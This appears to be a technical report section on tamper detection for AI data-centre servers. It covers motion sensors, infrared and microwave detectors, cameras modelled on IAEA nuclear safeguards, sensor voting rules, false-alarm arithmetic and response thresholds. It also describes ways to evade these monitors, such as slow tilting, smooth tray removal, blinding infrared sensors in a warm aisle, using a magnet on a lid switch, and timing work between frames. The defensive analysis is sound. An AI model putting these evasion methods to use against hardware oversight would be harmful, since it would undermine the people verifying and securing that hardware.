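*Integrated Tamper Detection System and Methods* (Camarda, Cook and colleagues, 2021), a patent, describes a small module that combines several sensors. Its example limits are 0.1 g for acceleration and 10° per second for rotation. The module takes both readings 25 times a second and compares them with a baseline from a ten-second period. Because an alarm depends on a change from recent readings, the module works at any mounting angle.

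The limits are fairly loose for a server. It takes a tilt of about 5.7° to change the reading by 0.1 g, which is equivalent to lifting one end of an 80 cm tray by 8 cm. The moving baseline also lets slow changes through. If the baseline is a plain average of the previous ten seconds, it lags five seconds behind a steady tilt. Someone who tips the device by one degree per second stays within 5° of the baseline, or 0.087 g, and rotates it at a tenth of the gyroscope's limit. They could lay the device on its side in a minute and a half without exceeding either limit.

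An accelerometer would detect even a slow tilt of the tray if the system stored the direction of gravity when staff closed and sealed the enclosure, then compared later readings with it. This would also cause a false alarm whenever a floor tile sinks or staff level the rack again.

### Filtering out the fans

A fan turning 12,000 times a minute shakes the tray 200 times a second. If the software reads the accelerometer only 25 times a second, it takes one reading every eight shakes, always at the same point in the vibration's cycle. The vibration then looks like a constant offset, much like a tilt. If the fan speeds up to 201 turns a second, the vibration looks like a slow rocking once a second. Engineers prevent this by filtering out fast vibration before they lower the sampling rate, or by sampling much faster than the fan turns.

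Averaging the readings over a second removes most fan vibration and preserves tilt, but it also hides the brief knocks of someone working on the machine. A knock from a screwdriver that reaches 1 g for five milliseconds adds only 0.005 g to a one-second average. A useful system therefore needs a slow filter for tilt and a fast one for knocks. The fast filter's threshold must be higher than the vibration at full fan speed, unless the software adjusts the threshold as the fan speed changes.

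The threshold for knocks can be much lower in a tray without fans, but pumps, hard drives, doors and work on neighbouring trays still shake the rack. One laboratory design spins a mesh around the hardware so that an accelerometer can detect anyone slowing the mesh down.

### A tray that slides out gently

If a technician smoothly brings a tray up to 5 cm per second over two seconds, the acceleration is 0.025 metres per second squared, or about 0.0025 g. That is a fortieth of the limit in Camarda and colleagues' example. If the fans shake the tray by 0.05 g, the vibration is twenty times as large as the acceleration from the technician's movement.

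Averaging might still recover such a small signal from the vibration, but the result would be ambiguous because a tilt of a seventh of a degree produces the same reading. A tray tilts that much if its rails sag by 2 mm over 80 cm. There is also no acceleration to measure while the tray moves at a steady speed. If it takes two seconds to start and two to stop, it moves at a steady speed for 14 of the 18 seconds it needs to travel the whole 80 cm.

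Software also cannot reliably work out how far the tray has moved, because it would have to add up the acceleration to get speed, and then the speed to get distance. A constant error of only 0.001 g in the measured acceleration would produce a distance error of about 1.6 metres after 18 seconds, twice the length of the tray. Real rails are less smooth than in this example, and friction may well cause a jolt that exceeds the threshold, but a patient insider can practise moving the tray smoothly.

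A position switch at the back of the rack detects whether the tray is fully in place, however slowly someone moves it. If the switch is mounted on the rack rather than the tray, the rack can keep powering it after the tray is removed. A missed heartbeat would also reveal the removal, but not its cause.

The module that Camarda and colleagues describe has a setting for drawers, which works out the main axis of movement and applies the 0.1 g limit only to acceleration in other directions. This suits a drawer that people open every day, but it is poorly suited to detecting the removal of a server tray, because the tray slides out of its rack along the excluded axis.

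An inertial sensor on the tray itself is more useful after the tray has been removed. If it has a battery, it can show that somebody carried the tray away or put it down on a bench. Camarda and colleagues report that their low-power accelerometer draws 36 µA and the microcontroller that reads it draws 30 mA. A 220 mAh coin cell could run the accelerometer alone for about eight months but the microcontroller for only seven hours, so the microcontroller has to sleep until the accelerometer wakes it.

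### Servers on the road

Camarda and colleagues note that accelerometers work well on stationary objects, but that constant motion, as in a vehicle, makes detection harder. A lorry can shake, tilt and brake for hours, so an alarm threshold of 0.1 g would cause many false alarms while a server is being transported.

*Tamper Detection Systems and Methods for Electronic Devices Carried by Mobile Equipment* (2023), a patent application, proposes a second sensor, mounted on the vehicle. Software subtracts the vehicle's motion from the server's to find how the server has moved relative to the vehicle. If the server's angle or position changes by more than a set amount, the system can stop the server from powering up or block access to its data. An authorised person can send a secure instruction to suspend this response.

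The same method could work in a data centre, with the second sensor on the frame of the rack. A passing trolley shakes both sensors, while someone handling one tray shakes mainly the sensor on that tray. The method suits slow movements better than fan vibration, because the two sets of readings must line up in time. At 200 cycles a second, a timing error of one millisecond is a fifth of a cycle, and subtracting two equal vibrations that far out of step leaves a vibration about 18% larger than either one.

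A thief who takes the whole lorry or rack moves both sensors together, so the difference between their readings stays near zero. The system therefore also has to check location or total movement. The application also suggests that the BMC could run the detection software. This would require one less component, but the alarm would be as exposed to network intruders as a lid switch that reports through the BMC.

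### Passive infrared detectors

A passive infrared (PIR) detector measures the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off. A lens or mirror divides the room into zones and directs the radiation onto two sensing elements with opposite wiring, so their signals cancel if the whole room warms evenly. A person walking across the zones affects one element and then the other, which makes the combined signal swing up and down.

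The size of the swing depends on the contrast between the person and the background, which is a problem in a data centre's hot aisle, the corridor where the servers blow their exhaust. A surface at 32 °C, roughly the temperature of skin, radiates about 73 watts per square metre more than a wall at 20 °C, but only 6 watts per square metre more than a wall at 31 °C. A wall at 40 °C radiates about 54 watts per square metre more than the person, so the detector can work again.

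The temperature of an air-cooled hot aisle may pass through the blind range whenever the workload changes. With air entering at 20 °C, the 14 kW machine in the earlier example exhausts air at about 25 °C when idle and 43 °C at full load. An insider who can schedule jobs might deliberately hold the aisle near skin temperature.

Hot moving air also causes false alarms, mainly by heating other things. It can warm a blanking panel or a plastic curtain in the detector's view, make the curtain swing, or heat the front of the detector unevenly. A Siemens product table lists draught protection, temperature compensation and white-light suppression among the detectors' features, which suggests that draughts, temperature changes and white light are common causes of false alarms. Security Magazine's *Stop nuisance alarms* adds animals, insects, moving objects and poor placement.

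A PIR detector may also miss a person who moves very slowly, because its electronics filter out gradual changes, or one who walks straight towards it, because they cross few zones. Ordinary glass blocks most of the infrared radiation from a body, so the detector may not register a person behind a glass door.

### Microwave detectors

A microwave detector sends out a radio signal and picks up its reflections. An approaching object raises the frequency of the reflection and a receding one lowers it, which is the Doppler effect. The shift is twice the object's speed times the transmitted frequency, divided by the speed of light. Siemens lists a frequency of 2.45 GHz for one detector, so a person walking towards it at 1 metre per second shifts the frequency by about 16 Hz.

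Air temperature barely affects this method. It responds best to someone moving towards or away from the detector, whereas a PIR detector responds best to someone crossing its view. Both types of detector may stop responding to a person who stands still in front of an open server.

Loose cable labels, plastic curtains and rattling rack doors can set off a microwave detector, though moving air does not. The blade tips of a 4 cm fan turning 12,000 times a minute move at 25 metres per second and shift the frequency of the reflected signal by about 410 cycles per second, which a filter can distinguish from the shift caused by someone walking. But when a fan starts or stops, its blades briefly move at walking speed. Microwaves also pass through plastic, glass and thin partitions, so somebody in the next corridor may cause a false alarm. Metal racks reflect microwaves, leaving areas behind the racks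 uncovered.

### Requiring both signals

PIR and microwave detectors have different causes of false alarms, so manufacturers combine them in one housing. The dual-technology models in Keenfinity's *Intrusion detectors product overview* raise an alarm only when both detectors trigger at the same time. A warm gust affects only the PIR detector, and a person walking behind a partition affects only the microwave detector, so neither would raise an alarm alone. A swinging plastic curtain with hot air behind it could still trigger both.

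An intruder can defeat a detector that requires both PIR and microwave signals by avoiding just one of them. In a hot aisle at skin temperature, the PIR sensor may not trigger, which blocks the alarm. The detector in *High Ceiling Mount Detector Engineers' Specifications* switches to microwave alone when the room is close to body temperature, or when it detects an attempt to camouflage an intruder. This restores detection but removes the protection against false alarms, which a hot aisle's many moving objects could cause.

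Someone with daytime access could also cover a detector while the alarm system is off and return at night. Siemens offers detectors with "antimasking", which raises a warning when something covers the unit.

Keenfinity claims that its detectors virtually eliminate false alarms, but a manufacturer's general claim is weak evidence of how they perform in a hot aisle. The detectors also cannot distinguish a malicious technician from an honest one, which is a larger problem, so they are most useful in a storeroom or a hall that should be empty. In a working AI data centre, staff would have to compare each detection with the maintenance schedule, and an insider with a genuine work order would pass that check.

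### Where to put a camera

A camera can show what the person is doing, depending on where it is.

A camera inside the enclosure could record a hand or a probe at close range, but the shallow space limits its view. In a tray 4.4 cm high, a lens in the lid with a 90° field of view covers a patch of the floor less than 9 cm wide. Covering a tray of 45 by 80 cm would take nearly 50 such cameras, even if no cold plates or cables were in the way. A fisheye lens has a wider view, but those parts would block much of it. The camera also needs a lamp, which would set off a light sensor in the same enclosure unless the circuit ignores readings taken while the lamp is on.

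A camera facing the rack can show which tray somebody pulled out, when, and whether they opened it. That person's back may hide the work, so a second camera at another angle helps. The cables and coolant joints that an attacker may want are often at the rear of the rack, where a camera at the front can't see them.

A room camera shows more people in less detail. If an image 2,500 pixels wide spans a 10-metre aisle, each pixel covers 4 mm. An open tray would be obvious at that resolution, but a probe 1 mm thick would probably not be visible. Room cameras are best for establishing who was there and what they carried in or out.

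Motion-detection software usually subtracts a reference picture from the current one, counts the pixels whose brightness has changed by more than a set amount, and raises an alarm if there are enough of them. Blinking status lamps, shadows, someone turning on the lights and a shaking camera mount all change pixels. Operators can exclude the lamps from the comparison, but this creates a blind area around each lamp. If the software keeps updating the reference, very slow changes become part of it and go undetected, as they do with the accelerometer's baseline. If it never updates the reference, a ladder left in the aisle keeps the alarm on until somebody removes the ladder.

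### Nuclear safeguards and the gap between frames

The most established use of cameras against an untrusted owner is in nuclear safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and its cameras record what happens at nuclear sites between inspectors' visits. In 2021 the IAEA maintained more than 1,300 of these cameras.

Most IAEA surveillance cameras take still pictures at intervals. Fournier (2016), in *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7*, gives a range from one second to ten minutes or more, and explains that stills save battery power and are easier to analyse than film. According to the IAEA's 2011 manual, *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment*, the interval should be short enough to capture at least two images of any item being moved, so that inspectors can tell which way it went. A fixed interval therefore has to be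 much shorter than the fastest possible removal. Longer intervals are acceptable in nuclear stores because, as the head of the agency's surveillance team told Fournier, moving the material may require a crane.

Cameras watching AI hardware need much shorter intervals between frames because people can handle much of it without a crane. Suppose a camera takes a frame every 300 seconds and someone needs 60 seconds to swap a drive. If the swap starts at a random time, the chance that a frame catches it is 60 ÷ 300, or 20%. An insider who knows the schedule can start just after one frame and finish before the next. The camera has to take a frame at least every 30 seconds to guarantee two frames during the swap.

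Random intervals prevent the insider from timing the swap. If the camera is equally likely to take a frame at any moment, and takes one every 300 seconds on average, the chance of catching a 60-second event is

1 − e^(−60/300) ≈ 18%

The chance of catching the insider on camera is slightly lower than 20% because random frames sometimes bunch together, but it is the same no matter when the insider starts. It rises to about 86% if the insider has to tamper with ten servers in ten separate minutes. The insider must not be able to tell when the camera takes a frame, so the camera should not have a lamp that flashes with each one.

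Continuous video leaves no gaps in the recording, so it would capture the whole swap. Darkness, a blocked view or a false scene can still defeat it, and it produces far more material to check.

Another solution is to let a different sensor trigger the camera. The IAEA designed its newer camera system to accept signals from electronic seals and other sensors. In an AI data centre, a lid switch or position switch could trigger the camera, so that every opening produces pictures even when routine frames are minutes apart. The agency also uses the Laser Curtain for Containment to detect anyone entering a defined area. In 2025 the IAEA reported that it had these curtains at five facilities in four states by the end of 2024. A similar curtain along a row of racks would not depend on aisle temperature, but every legitimate repair would interrupt it.

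### Signed frames and false scenes

An owner could try to hide tampering by replacing the live pictures with old ones. In *Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance*, Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues compare this replay attack to the casino robbery in *Ocean's Eleven*, in which the guards watch a recording while thieves empty the vault.

The standard defence is for the camera to sign each picture with a secret key, next to the image sensor and inside a tamper-indicating housing. An inspector can then check which camera produced the picture and whether anyone has altered it. If the signed data include the time and a frame number, the inspector can also tell when a picture is old or when one is missing from the sequence. The IAEA has also investigated identifying a camera by its sensor's noise, a faint pattern that differs from one device to the next.

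A camera's signature protects an image only after light reaches the sensor. If somebody puts a photograph of an untouched rack in front of the lens, the camera will still sign the resulting image. To counter this, Baldwin and colleagues suggest placing each camera in another's field of view. The IAEA's manual lists a laser rangefinder, then under development, for the same purpose. It could reveal a photograph just in front of the lens because the photograph would be much closer than the rack should be.

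Baldwin and colleagues also propose shining spots of light onto the scene in an unpredictable pattern and checking that the pictures show the same pattern. An old recording or a still photograph would lack the right spots. Their mock-up had light sources at four wavelengths, and a blue spot on a toolbox was visible to the naked eye even in a brightly lit room. They had not yet automated the search for the pattern and did not test the method against an attacker.

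The indicator lamps that operators can blink through Redfish could serve a similar purpose. An inspector could request a random sequence of blinks and check for it in the video. A photograph would fail this test, but an owner could pass the request on to a second rack that stands in for the real one.

Cameras have two simpler weaknesses, darkness and obstruction. The IAEA warns that a loss of light eventually makes the record inconclusive, and it developed a battery-powered LED lamp as a backup. Cameras in a data centre that runs with its lights off would need such a lamp, infrared lighting, or lights that come on when someone enters. Blocked views and dark frames should count as alarms, because an inspector cannot tell from a black picture whether a power cut was innocent or deliberate.

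### Storage and review

Storage was once a serious limit. One older IAEA camera could hold up to 150,000 images on a 2 GB card. The card would fill in about 17 months at one frame every 300 seconds, but in 42 hours at one frame per second. At the same image size, a year of frames taken every second would need about 420 GB, which is easy to store today.

Reviewing the frames is harder. A camera that takes one frame per second produces 86,400 a day, and a person who could judge ten frames a second would need about 2.4 hours to review them. At one frame every 300 seconds, the camera produces 288 a day, which the same person could review in about half a minute.

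Fournier describes how software finds movement and inspectors decide whether it matches the site's normal and reported operations. *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)* describes a newer tool that synchronises recordings from several cameras so that a reviewer can follow an object from one view to another. In 2025 the IAEA reported that it had authorised deep-learning image analysis at seven Canadian facilities and that this substantially reduced inspectors' review time. The agency did not report the share of suspicious events that the software misses, which matters more for tamper detection than the time saved.

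The timing of the review also matters. If inspectors collect the pictures months later, the camera provides tamper evidence, which may be enough against a covert adversary. To be useful against a thief, the camera has to send its pictures off site at once, and somebody has to act on them. Some IAEA cameras transmit almost immediately, while others store their pictures until the inspectors' next visit.

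The agency reports that its surveillance systems, seals and other unattended instruments had an availability above 99.9% in the year to mid-2025. It calculates this from the number of system failures, so the figure measures the equipment's reliability rather than the probability of detecting a diversion.

The way nuclear inspectors use cameras carries over best to stores of spare or idle AI hardware. The IAEA's manual says that cameras work best in storage areas where few activities could look like the removal of material. In a large AI data centre, almost any of the daily repairs could look like tampering, so inspectors would have to check the images against maintenance records, which the owner writes.

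Safeguards cameras also take a long time to replace. According to the 2011 manual, the agency was expected to finish changing to its new system by 2020, but in 2025 the change was still not quite complete. In *Beyond the Next Generation Surveillance System*, Finker, Moeslinger and Rocchi (2016) had expected the new system's technology to start becoming obsolete in 2025. AI servers change much faster, so a camera made to fit inside one type of tray could be out of date before inspectors approved it.

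### What the operator gives up

Room cameras record staff routines and deliveries. Views of the racks can reveal how many accelerators a company has and how it connects them, and a camera inside the enclosure may show an unreleased board design. Encryption keeps the pictures from outsiders, but the inspector still has to look at them. An operator would therefore prefer narrow views and long intervals between pictures, but these also make it easier for an attacker to avoid being recorded.

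Distrust of surveillance cameras led to a dispute at Karaj in Iran. According to Israel Hayom's *Iran says inspecting new IAEA surveillance cameras for nuclear site* (2021), some in Iran suspected that hackers had used the IAEA's cameras to help carry out an attack in June 2021. The head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, called the idea absurd and said that the cameras were tamper-proof and could not send data out once installed.

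Data kept only on site can be lost. The agency could not recover the memory cards destroyed in June, and Grossi said he had doubts about a missing memory unit. A camera that transmits its pictures would have preserved a copy elsewhere, but it would also have given the operator more reason to worry about spying. An AI company guarding its designs would face the same choice.

The IAEA can reduce the distrust by sharing equipment. It designed its newer cameras for joint use with states and other inspectorates. The sensitive parts are in a sealed core, so others can replace the remaining parts without putting the pictures' authenticity in doubt. The agency also has a legal basis for its cameras. *Containment and Surveillance* (2021), from ESARDA, the European association for safeguards research, explains that the IAEA has to cooperate with governments, while the European Commission may work directly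 with the operators of nuclear sites. Inspectors of AI data centres would need an agreement with either governments or operators before they could install cameras.

### The movement sensors and cameras compared

| Sensor | Detects | Misses | Ordinary false triggers | Air-cooled server | Liquid-cooled server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerometer | Tilting, knocks, carrying, rough removal | Smooth sliding, careful work on a stationary tray | Fans, doors, trolleys, work on neighbouring trays, transport | Fair for tilt, poor for gentle movement | Better if the tray has no fans, but still needs a position switch |
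| Gyroscope | Turning, including about the vertical | Straight movement, very slow turning | Vibration, drift, transport | Fair as an addition to an accelerometer | Fair to good as an addition |
| Passive infrared detector | A person crossing its view | People at background temperature, slow movement, anyone behind glass | Heated panels, draughts, sunlight, insects | Poor in a hot aisle, fair in a cold one | Fair to good if the aisle stays cool |
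| Microwave detector | A person approaching or leaving | People standing still or behind metal racks | Curtains, loose doors, fans starting or stopping, people beyond thin walls | Fair | Fair to good, with less moving air |
| Dual-technology detector | A person who triggers both halves | Anyone who avoids either half | Events that affect both halves, authorised staff | Fair, but may fall back to microwave alone in a hot aisle | Good in rooms that should be empty |
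| Camera inside the enclosure | Hands, tools and changed parts within its view | Anything behind other parts, work in darkness | Status lamps, vibration, maintenance | Poor, with little space and many obstructions | Poor to fair, with cold plates and hoses in the way |
| Camera facing the rack | Removal and opening of trays | Work behind a technician's back, events between frames, false scenes | Maintenance, shadows, blinking lamps | Good if somebody reviews the pictures | Good if somebody reviews the pictures |
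| Room camera | People, equipment entering or leaving | Small tools, fine work, events between frames, false scenes | Authorised staff, changes in lighting | Fair, mainly for identifying people | Fair, mainly for identifying people |

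## How combining sensors changes detection and false alarms

Every sensor described so far misses some kinds of tampering and sometimes triggers when nobody is tampering. Engineers can put several in one enclosure, but they then need a rule to combine their signals into a single alarm. With the same three sensors, one rule can cause almost 30,000 times as many false alarms as another.

### Any one, all three, or two of three

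In a hypothetical example, a fleet has 10,000 enclosures with three sensors in each. Every sensor has a 90% chance of detecting an act of tampering and a 1% chance of a false alarm on any given day. The sensors are independent, so one triggering doesn't change the chance that another will. With only one sensor per enclosure, the fleet would have about 100 false alarms a day.

Under an OR rule, any one sensor can raise the alarm. The system misses tampering only if all three sensors miss it, so it detects

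1 − (1 − 0.9)³ = 99.9%

of the attacks. An enclosure gets through a day without a false alarm only if all three sensors stay quiet, which has a probability of 0.99³, or about 97.03%. The remaining 2.97% amounts to 297 false alarms a day across the fleet. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, raise this problem for AI training, where false alerts that are rare on any one chip can still disrupt a cluster of thousands.

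Under an AND rule, all three sensors have to trigger. The chance of a false alarm falls to 0.01³, or one in a million per enclosure per day, so the fleet averages one every 100 days. Detection also falls, to 0.9³ = 72.9%. *Intrusion Detection Systems and Subsystems* (Bowen, Sohinki and Potter, 2017), a guide for sites licensed by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), applies the same calculation to motion detectors that combine two technologies. Two sensors that each detect 95% of intruders detect only 90% when both have to trigger, which the guide warns may be too low for some facilities.

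A k-of-n rule raises an alarm when at least *k* of *n* sensors trigger. If each sensor triggers with probability *p*, the probability of an alarm is

Σ C(*n*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), summed from *j* = *k* to *j* = *n*

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* sensors from *n*. OR is the case *k* = 1, and AND is the case *k* = *n*. For two of three, detection is 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 97.2%. The same formula with *p* = 0.01 gives a false-alarm probability of 0.0298% per enclosure, or about 3 a day for the fleet. Two-of-three therefore beats a single sensor on both counts.

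According to *Theoretical Bounds in Minimax Decentralized Hypothesis Testing*, a 2013 paper on networks of detectors, the best way to combine yes-or-no signals from identical, independent sensors is always a k-of-n rule, which raises an alarm when at least k of the n sensors trigger. Because the sensors are identical, only the number that trigger matters, not which ones. Adding sensors improves the result further. A three-of-five rule would detect 99.1% of attacks with about one false alarm every ten days.

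### Triggers close together

In these daily figures, two triggers on the same day count as related, even if they are many hours apart. Tampering usually disturbs several sensors within minutes, so a system can ignore triggers that are further apart.

Suppose that two sensors have to trigger within the same ten-minute slot. A day has 144 slots, and if false alarms are spread evenly, each sensor has a chance of 0.01 ÷ 144 of triggering falsely in any one of them. The chance that two of the three do so in the same slot, added up over the day and the fleet, is

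10,000 × 144 × 3 × (0.01 ÷ 144)² ≈ 0.02 a day

or about one false alarm every seven weeks instead of three a day.

Fixed slots can miss a pair of triggers a minute apart if a slot boundary falls between them. A sliding window avoids this by accepting any two triggers less than ten minutes apart, but it roughly doubles the false alarms to 0.04 a day.

An attacker can also avoid an alarm under the two-of-three rule by leaving enough time between steps. With a ten-minute window, someone who lifts the lid, waits 20 minutes and then moves the tray triggers two sensors without raising an alarm. A longer window makes this harder, but false alarms rise in proportion to its length, so a one-hour window produces six times as many.

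A sensor should count as triggered for as long as the condition it detects lasts. If a lid stays open for two hours, the lid switch should count as triggered for the whole two hours, and anything another sensor detects in that time completes the pair. A latch keeps the signal on after somebody closes the lid, until it is reset. But a latch also keeps a false alarm on, so a later signal from another sensor can complete the pair. If nobody resets the latch until the end of the day, most of the benefit of the time window is lost.

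### One event that triggers several sensors

The same arithmetic underestimates false alarms under a rule that requires all three sensors to trigger in the same ten-minute slot, because it assumes that the sensors give false alarms independently. It predicts one false alarm across the whole fleet in about 5,700 years, but a single electrical surge can trigger every sensor in an enclosure, and surges are far more frequent than that.

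Reactor engineers have long dealt with this problem, since a common cause can disable a pump and its backup together. A risk-assessment handbook from the NRC describes a simple correction, the beta-factor model. It divides each component's failures into those that affect only that component and a share, β, that affect the whole group at once. The same calculation works for false alarms.

If β is 0.1, each sensor's 1% daily chance of a false alarm is made up of a 0.9% chance of triggering independently and a 0.1% chance of an event that triggers all three sensors. Such events produce 10 false alarms a day across the fleet. Under the two-of-three rule, coincidences between independent triggers add about 2.4, for a total of about 12 a day, compared with 3 if all triggers were independent.

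| Rule | Detection | False alarms a day, independent sensors | False alarms a day, one-tenth from a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor only | 90% | 100 | 100 |
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 297 | 277 |
| Two of three, same day | 97.2% | 3.0 | 12.4 |
| Two of three, same ten minutes | Up to 97.2% | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| All three, same day | 72.9% | 0.01 | 10.0 |

The stricter the rule, the more a common cause of false alarms weakens it. The ten-minute window loses most of its benefit because a surge triggers all the sensors within the same second. Adding sensors doesn't help much either. A three-of-five rule would still give about 10 false alarms a day if the common cause triggered all five.

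The beta-factor model is crude because it ignores events that affect only some of the group. The NRC's reactor models use the alpha-factor model, which has separate probabilities for events that affect exactly two components, exactly three, and so on. The difference can matter. If every shared false alarm involved only two of the three sensors, the two-of-three rule would give about 17 false alarms a day, while the all-three rule would give about one a week.

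The handbook lists four things that components can share that may make them fail together: service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance. Three sensors in one AI tray may well share all four. They sit in the same hot air, draw power from the same supply and report to the same small computer, and the same technician works on them. Using different kinds of sensor removes only some of these shared factors. At the Sequoyah nuclear plant in 1998, for example, the packing failed on two backup feedwater pumps, although one had a motor drive and the other a turbine drive.

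Bowen and colleagues describe an alarm system in a draughty room, where moving air disturbs an ultrasonic detector and the temperature changes it brings can trigger an infrared one. Requiring both signals therefore gives less protection against false alarms than it appears to. They recommend pairing the infrared detector with a microwave one instead. In an AI server, a sudden change in workload could similarly trigger several sensors at once by changing temperature, fan vibration and air pressure together.

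Repairs are probably the largest source of false alarms that involve several sensors at once in an AI data centre. The fault rate in Meta's Llama 3 training run implies up to 17 repairs a day for 10,000 trays of four GPUs, if every hardware fault meant opening a tray. Each opening would set off the lid switch, the light sensor and the accelerometer within seconds. No voting rule can filter out these alarms, because the sensors respond the same way to a repair and an attack. The system has to check the alarms against work orders instead.

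Sensors can also miss an attack for a shared reason, such as a flat battery. If a tenth of each sensor's misses have a common cause, detection under the OR rule falls from 99.9% to 98.9%, so the system misses about one attack in 93 instead of one in 1,000. Correlation therefore also affects the choice of *k*. *Robust Cooperative Spectrum Sensing for Disaster Relief Networks in Correlated Environments* (2009), which deals with radio detectors, sets the number of votes according to the detectors' quality, the correlation between their decisions and the false-alarm rate the operator will accept.

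### An attacker who chooses the method

A sensor with a 90% detection probability might catch every attack method nine times out of ten, or it might always catch nine methods and never catch a tenth. The two kinds of sensor perform equally well against attackers who pick a method at random, but an attacker who has studied the second kind will use the method it misses.

Three copies of that second sensor would all miss the same method, so the OR rule would detect none of this attacker's attempts, rather than 99.9% of them. If an enclosure instead has three different sensors, each missing a different one of the ten methods, every method triggers at least two sensors. The OR rule and the two-of-three rule then detect all ten methods. The AND rule detects only seven, so the attacker can use any of the other three.

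To defeat a *k*-of-*n* rule, an attacker has to keep *n* − *k* + 1 sensors from triggering. With three sensors, that means all three under OR, two under two-of-three, and one under AND. An insider who holds a magnet against a magnetic lid switch and works in the dark defeats both the switch and a light sensor, so a two-of-three rule that includes them fails however well the third sensor works. A dual-technology motion detector usually follows an AND rule, so Bowen and colleagues advise against using one in place of two separate sensors where security has to be high.

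The US Department of Energy's *Complementary Intrusion Detection Sensors* calls sensors complementary if each makes up for the other's weaknesses in detection, nuisance alarms and vulnerability to defeat. Sensors of different modalities don't always meet this definition. A lid switch, a light sensor and a differential pressure sensor respond to three different quantities, but a 3 mm hole drilled in an air-cooled tray would probably trigger none of them. Sensors of different modalities may also fail together if the attacker can cut their shared power supply, take over the BMC that reports their alarms, or persuade a colleague to put the tray in maintenance mode. Designers therefore need to list the attacks and check how many sensors would still trigger under each one.

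Testers can allow for a clever attacker by measuring detection against the attack method most likely to succeed. Bowen and colleagues describe a test for the microwave sensors around a nuclear site that consists of 30 crawls through the detection zone and is intended to show at least 90% detection with 95% confidence. The test is meant to represent a 35 kg intruder. Adults that light are hard to find, so most sites drag a 30 cm-wide aluminium ball through the zone instead.

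If a sensor detected exactly 90% of crawlers, it would catch 30 in a row only about 4% of the time, so 30 passes without a miss meet the standard. Showing 99.9% detection with the same confidence would take about 3,000 passes without a miss. An operator who claims 99.9% for an OR rule has probably multiplied the sensors' separate miss rates, which is valid only if the sensors miss independently of each other.

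### Why nearly every alarm is false

Someone who receives an alarm needs to know how likely it is to be real. Bayes' rule gives the answer. If *T* stands for tampering and *A* for an alarm,

P(*T* | *A*) = P(*A* | *T*) × P(*T*) ÷ [P(*A* | *T*) × P(*T*) + P(*A* | no *T*) × P(no *T*)]

Suppose the fleet has one real intrusion a year. The chance that a given enclosure is the target on a given day is then 1 in 3.65 million. With 97.2% detection and a 0.0298% chance of a false alarm per enclosure per day, the fleet has about 1,088 false alarms a year and, on average, 0.97 real ones, so the probability that an alarm is real is about 0.09%.

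Perfect detection would raise the probability that an alarm is real only from 0.089% to 0.092%. Reducing false alarms has a much larger effect. With the ten-minute slots and independent sensors, the fleet has fewer than eight false alarms a year, and an alarm has an 11% chance of being real. With the common cause, the fleet has about 3,700 false alarms a year, and the chance falls to 0.03%.

People tend to overlook how rare the real event is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

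Axelsson then applies the rule to software that searches computer logs for intruders. He assumes a million log entries a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, software that catches all 20 can wrongly flag only one in 100,000 harmless entries. At 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expects that everyone would start ignoring them. He acknowledges that his inputs are assumptions, but any system that watches for rare events, including tamper sensors, needs a very low false alarm rate if most of its alarms are to be real.

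Attackers can take advantage of staff who have stopped believing alarms. Axelsson mentions old security lore that the time to get past an electronic alarm is during the day, when false alarms have made the guards careless. Bowen and colleagues warn that an intruder might also set off one alarm on purpose to keep the operator busy while others go unanswered.

### When a response is worth its cost

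An alarm that is probably false can still deserve a response if the possible loss is large enough. Let *q* be the probability that the alarm is real, *C* the cost of responding when nothing is wrong, and *L* the net loss that a response prevents when somebody is tampering. Responding to a false alarm wastes *C*, which happens with probability 1 − *q*. Ignoring a real one forgoes *L*, which happens with probability *q*. A response is worth its cost when

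*q* × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *C*

which rearranges to

*q* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

If erasing a server's keys unnecessarily costs $300,000 in lost work, and erasing them during a theft prevents a loss of $30 million, erasing is worthwhile only when the probability that an alarm is a real theft exceeds 0.3 ÷ 30.3, or about 1%. For the two-of-three alarm, that probability is only 0.09%. An operator who erased the keys at every alarm would spend about $326 million a year to prevent an average loss of $29 million.

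With the ten-minute slots and independent sensors, the same policy would cost about $2.3 million a year, and every alarm would be well above the threshold. But if a tenth of the false alarms have a common cause, the cost rises to about $1.1 billion. Wrongly assuming that the sensors are independent can therefore lead an operator to adopt an automatic response that is ruinously expensive.

*L* depends on how often the keys are erased in time. If that happens in only half of attacks, *L* falls to $15 million and the threshold doubles to about 2%. A high *C* can also attract saboteurs. If opening a lid and shining a torch inside is enough to erase the keys, a saboteur can cause $300,000 of damage that way.

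### From logging to destruction

The threshold depends on the cost of the response, so a system can use inexpensive responses for weak evidence and reserve expensive ones for strong evidence. The costs below are again illustrative, and all four thresholds apply when the response prevents a $30 million loss.

| Response | What it does | Cost if unnecessary | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Staff check the camera, the work orders and the server | $200 | 0.0007% |
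| Lock | The server stops work until two authorised people release it | $10,000 | 0.03% |
| Erase | The server deletes its keys, and staff later have to reload them | $300,000 | 1% |
| Disable | The hardware destroys itself | $3 million | 9% |

Logging uses very few resources, so the system can log every trigger before it takes any of these steps, even a single trigger that doesn't satisfy the voting rule. The log may later show a pattern, such as one light sensor that triggers every Tuesday night.

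An alarm with a 0.09% chance of being real justifies inspection and even a lock, but not erasure or destruction. Suppose inspection clears 99% of false alarms and confirms 95% of real ones. In a year, about 11 of the 1,088 false alarms would remain suspicious, along with an average of 0.92 real ones. An alarm that remains suspicious after inspection would then have about an 8% chance of being real, which is enough to justify erasing the keys.

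Inspection takes minutes, and an overt thief may need less time than that. An operator who fears such a thief has to let the system erase keys automatically, but only signals with very few harmless causes, such as a cut in a security mesh, should trigger the erasure. An immediate lock can also give the operator more time, and it is a safer automatic response because a pause in the work is much easier to undo than an erased key.

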